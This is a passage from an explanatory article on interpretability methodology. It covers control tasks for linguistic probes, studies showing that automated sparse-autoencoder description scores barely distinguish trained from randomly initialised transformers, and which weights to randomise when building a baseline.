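| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On the real task, ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points better than the untrained layers, and 0.1 points worse with the more flexible probe, so accuracy alone does not reveal what training added. The random labels show that the word is harder to identify from the second layer. Since the probe still does just as well on the real task, it must be relying on something other than the word's identity, presumably information about the word's role in the sentence. The untrained layers reach nearly the same accuracy because most English words have one usual part of speech, so recognising the word is almost enough.

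Trained and randomly initialised networks are easier to tell apart when the probe has less training data. Hewitt and Liang describe a study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained layers almost matched trained ones on parts of speech until the probe's training set was reduced. The trained layers then did significantly better. A probe can memorise labels only for words in its training set, so memorising suffers more when that set is small. Testing only on words that can be either nouns or verbs, such as "record", should have a similar effect.

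Selectivity also has a weakness, because accuracy on random labels depends on the embedding as well as the probe and so can't measure the probe alone. In the table, the same kind of probe scores from 65.2% to 75.7% on random labels, depending on the embedding. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method for this reason. Its probe, which prompts the language model for the answer, scored 74.5% on random parts of speech. That would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other results suggested otherwise.

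Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "control task". *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), another study of geographic knowledge, shuffles the targets among the items ten times and reports how much lower the error is on the real targets. This is close to a permutation test without the p-value, and it doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise about each name.

The idea also works for cues other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. Activations from earlier in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position.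 Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so position predicts them as well as before. On this second control, all 50 probes at the main layers did worse than on the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Attributes can also be written by a language model instead of taken from existing labels. With sparse autoencoders, researchers often ask a language model to describe each feature after reading texts that activate it. They then score the description by whether a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores require a trained network.

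They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each. The first had random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix. The second kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. The third used the model's weights from before training. The fourth was the trained model with meaningless input, in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

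Descriptions of 100 features were scored for each autoencoder. In the largest model, the random versions scored about as well as the trained one, while the version with meaningless input scored close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more clearly in the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations showed a similar pattern.

The meaningless input shows that the random networks' scores come from the consistency of their token vectors. Both kinds of network involve random numbers, but a randomised network gives each token the same vector every time, and the autoencoder needs this consistency. One feature in a randomised network responded to "Christian" both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. These features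 detect a token regardless of its meaning, so their activity is easy to predict.

Random layers don't destroy this structure. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D turns them into coordinates. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a new mixture of the same few features, which an autoencoder may be able to recover. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with nonlinear steps can even make activations look sparser than their input.

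Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many tokens while still having an accurate description. In the randomised models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, and those with a wider spread tended to have worse descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average score doesn't show autoencoders finding more in trained networks, not that they find nothing more.

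According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but attributed them in part to how the descriptions were generated and scored. This second-hand account fits the finding about single tokens. If most features in both networks are easy to describe, the average score hardly depends on the few that are more complex.

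Earlier studies had found larger differences. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, who found that description scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues, whose autoencoders found much more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because words are already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare or correspond to any single part of the input. If so, a random network is a much tougher comparison for text than for chess.

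*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes the autoencoder's encoder or decoder at random values, rather than randomising the network being analysed. This comparison tests whether the autoencoder needed to learn its features, and would be informative even if the network were perfectly trained.

### Which weights to randomise

One objection to this approach is that a random network is too easy to beat. Training changes almost everything about a network, so a trained one may do better on many attributes for the same general reason, such as representing a text's subject better. Beating random weights then shows that training helped, but not that the network learned the attribute in question. ELMo's second layer shows the opposite problem. Random layers can preserve word identity better than trained ones, which can make them hard to beat on a task where word identity is nearly enough.

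The method of drawing random weights also matters. In the autoencoder study, random networks with weights at the same scale as the trained model's resembled that model more closely than the untrained model did. A trained network could therefore outperform its own initialisation without outperforming a random network of matching scale. In that case, part of its advantage over the initialisation would come from the size of its weights, not from what it learned about language.

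Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network still mixes and transforms its input. An analysis that correctly describes this is mistaken only when someone presents the result as evidence of what the network learned.

Randomising only part of a network allows a more specific comparison.

| What is randomised | What stays | What a better score for the trained network supports |
|---|---|---|
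| All weights | Architecture, text and labels | Training made the attribute easier to read |
| Transformer blocks | Trained token embeddings | Trained blocks preserve or add more than random ones |
| One block | All other weights | The score depends on what that block learned |

The place experiment used the second kind. It can't show whether training put location information into the token embeddings, because every randomised network kept the trained embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would test this. Even then, R² would probably not fall to zero, because a probe could still learn that places whose names contain a certain token tend to be in France.

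Randomising one block is harder to interpret because the later blocks were trained on that block's normal output, and random weights give them input unlike any in training. If the score falls at a later layer, the block may have supplied the attribute, or its random output may have disrupted the blocks that did. Measuring the score immediately after the randomised block, as well as at the end, would help distinguish these two explanations.

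Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations of the activations, but these only test whether individual coordinates are special and don't change a linear probe's score.

Using partly trained networks as the comparison answers the objection that random weights are too easy to beat. Comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoints shows when an attribute became readable and whether this happened at the same time as everything else. A network that learned the same task without needing the attribute is an even stricter comparison. Ravichander and colleagues' past-tense networks encoded tense about as well as the others, so beating random weights would not have shown that the task required tense.
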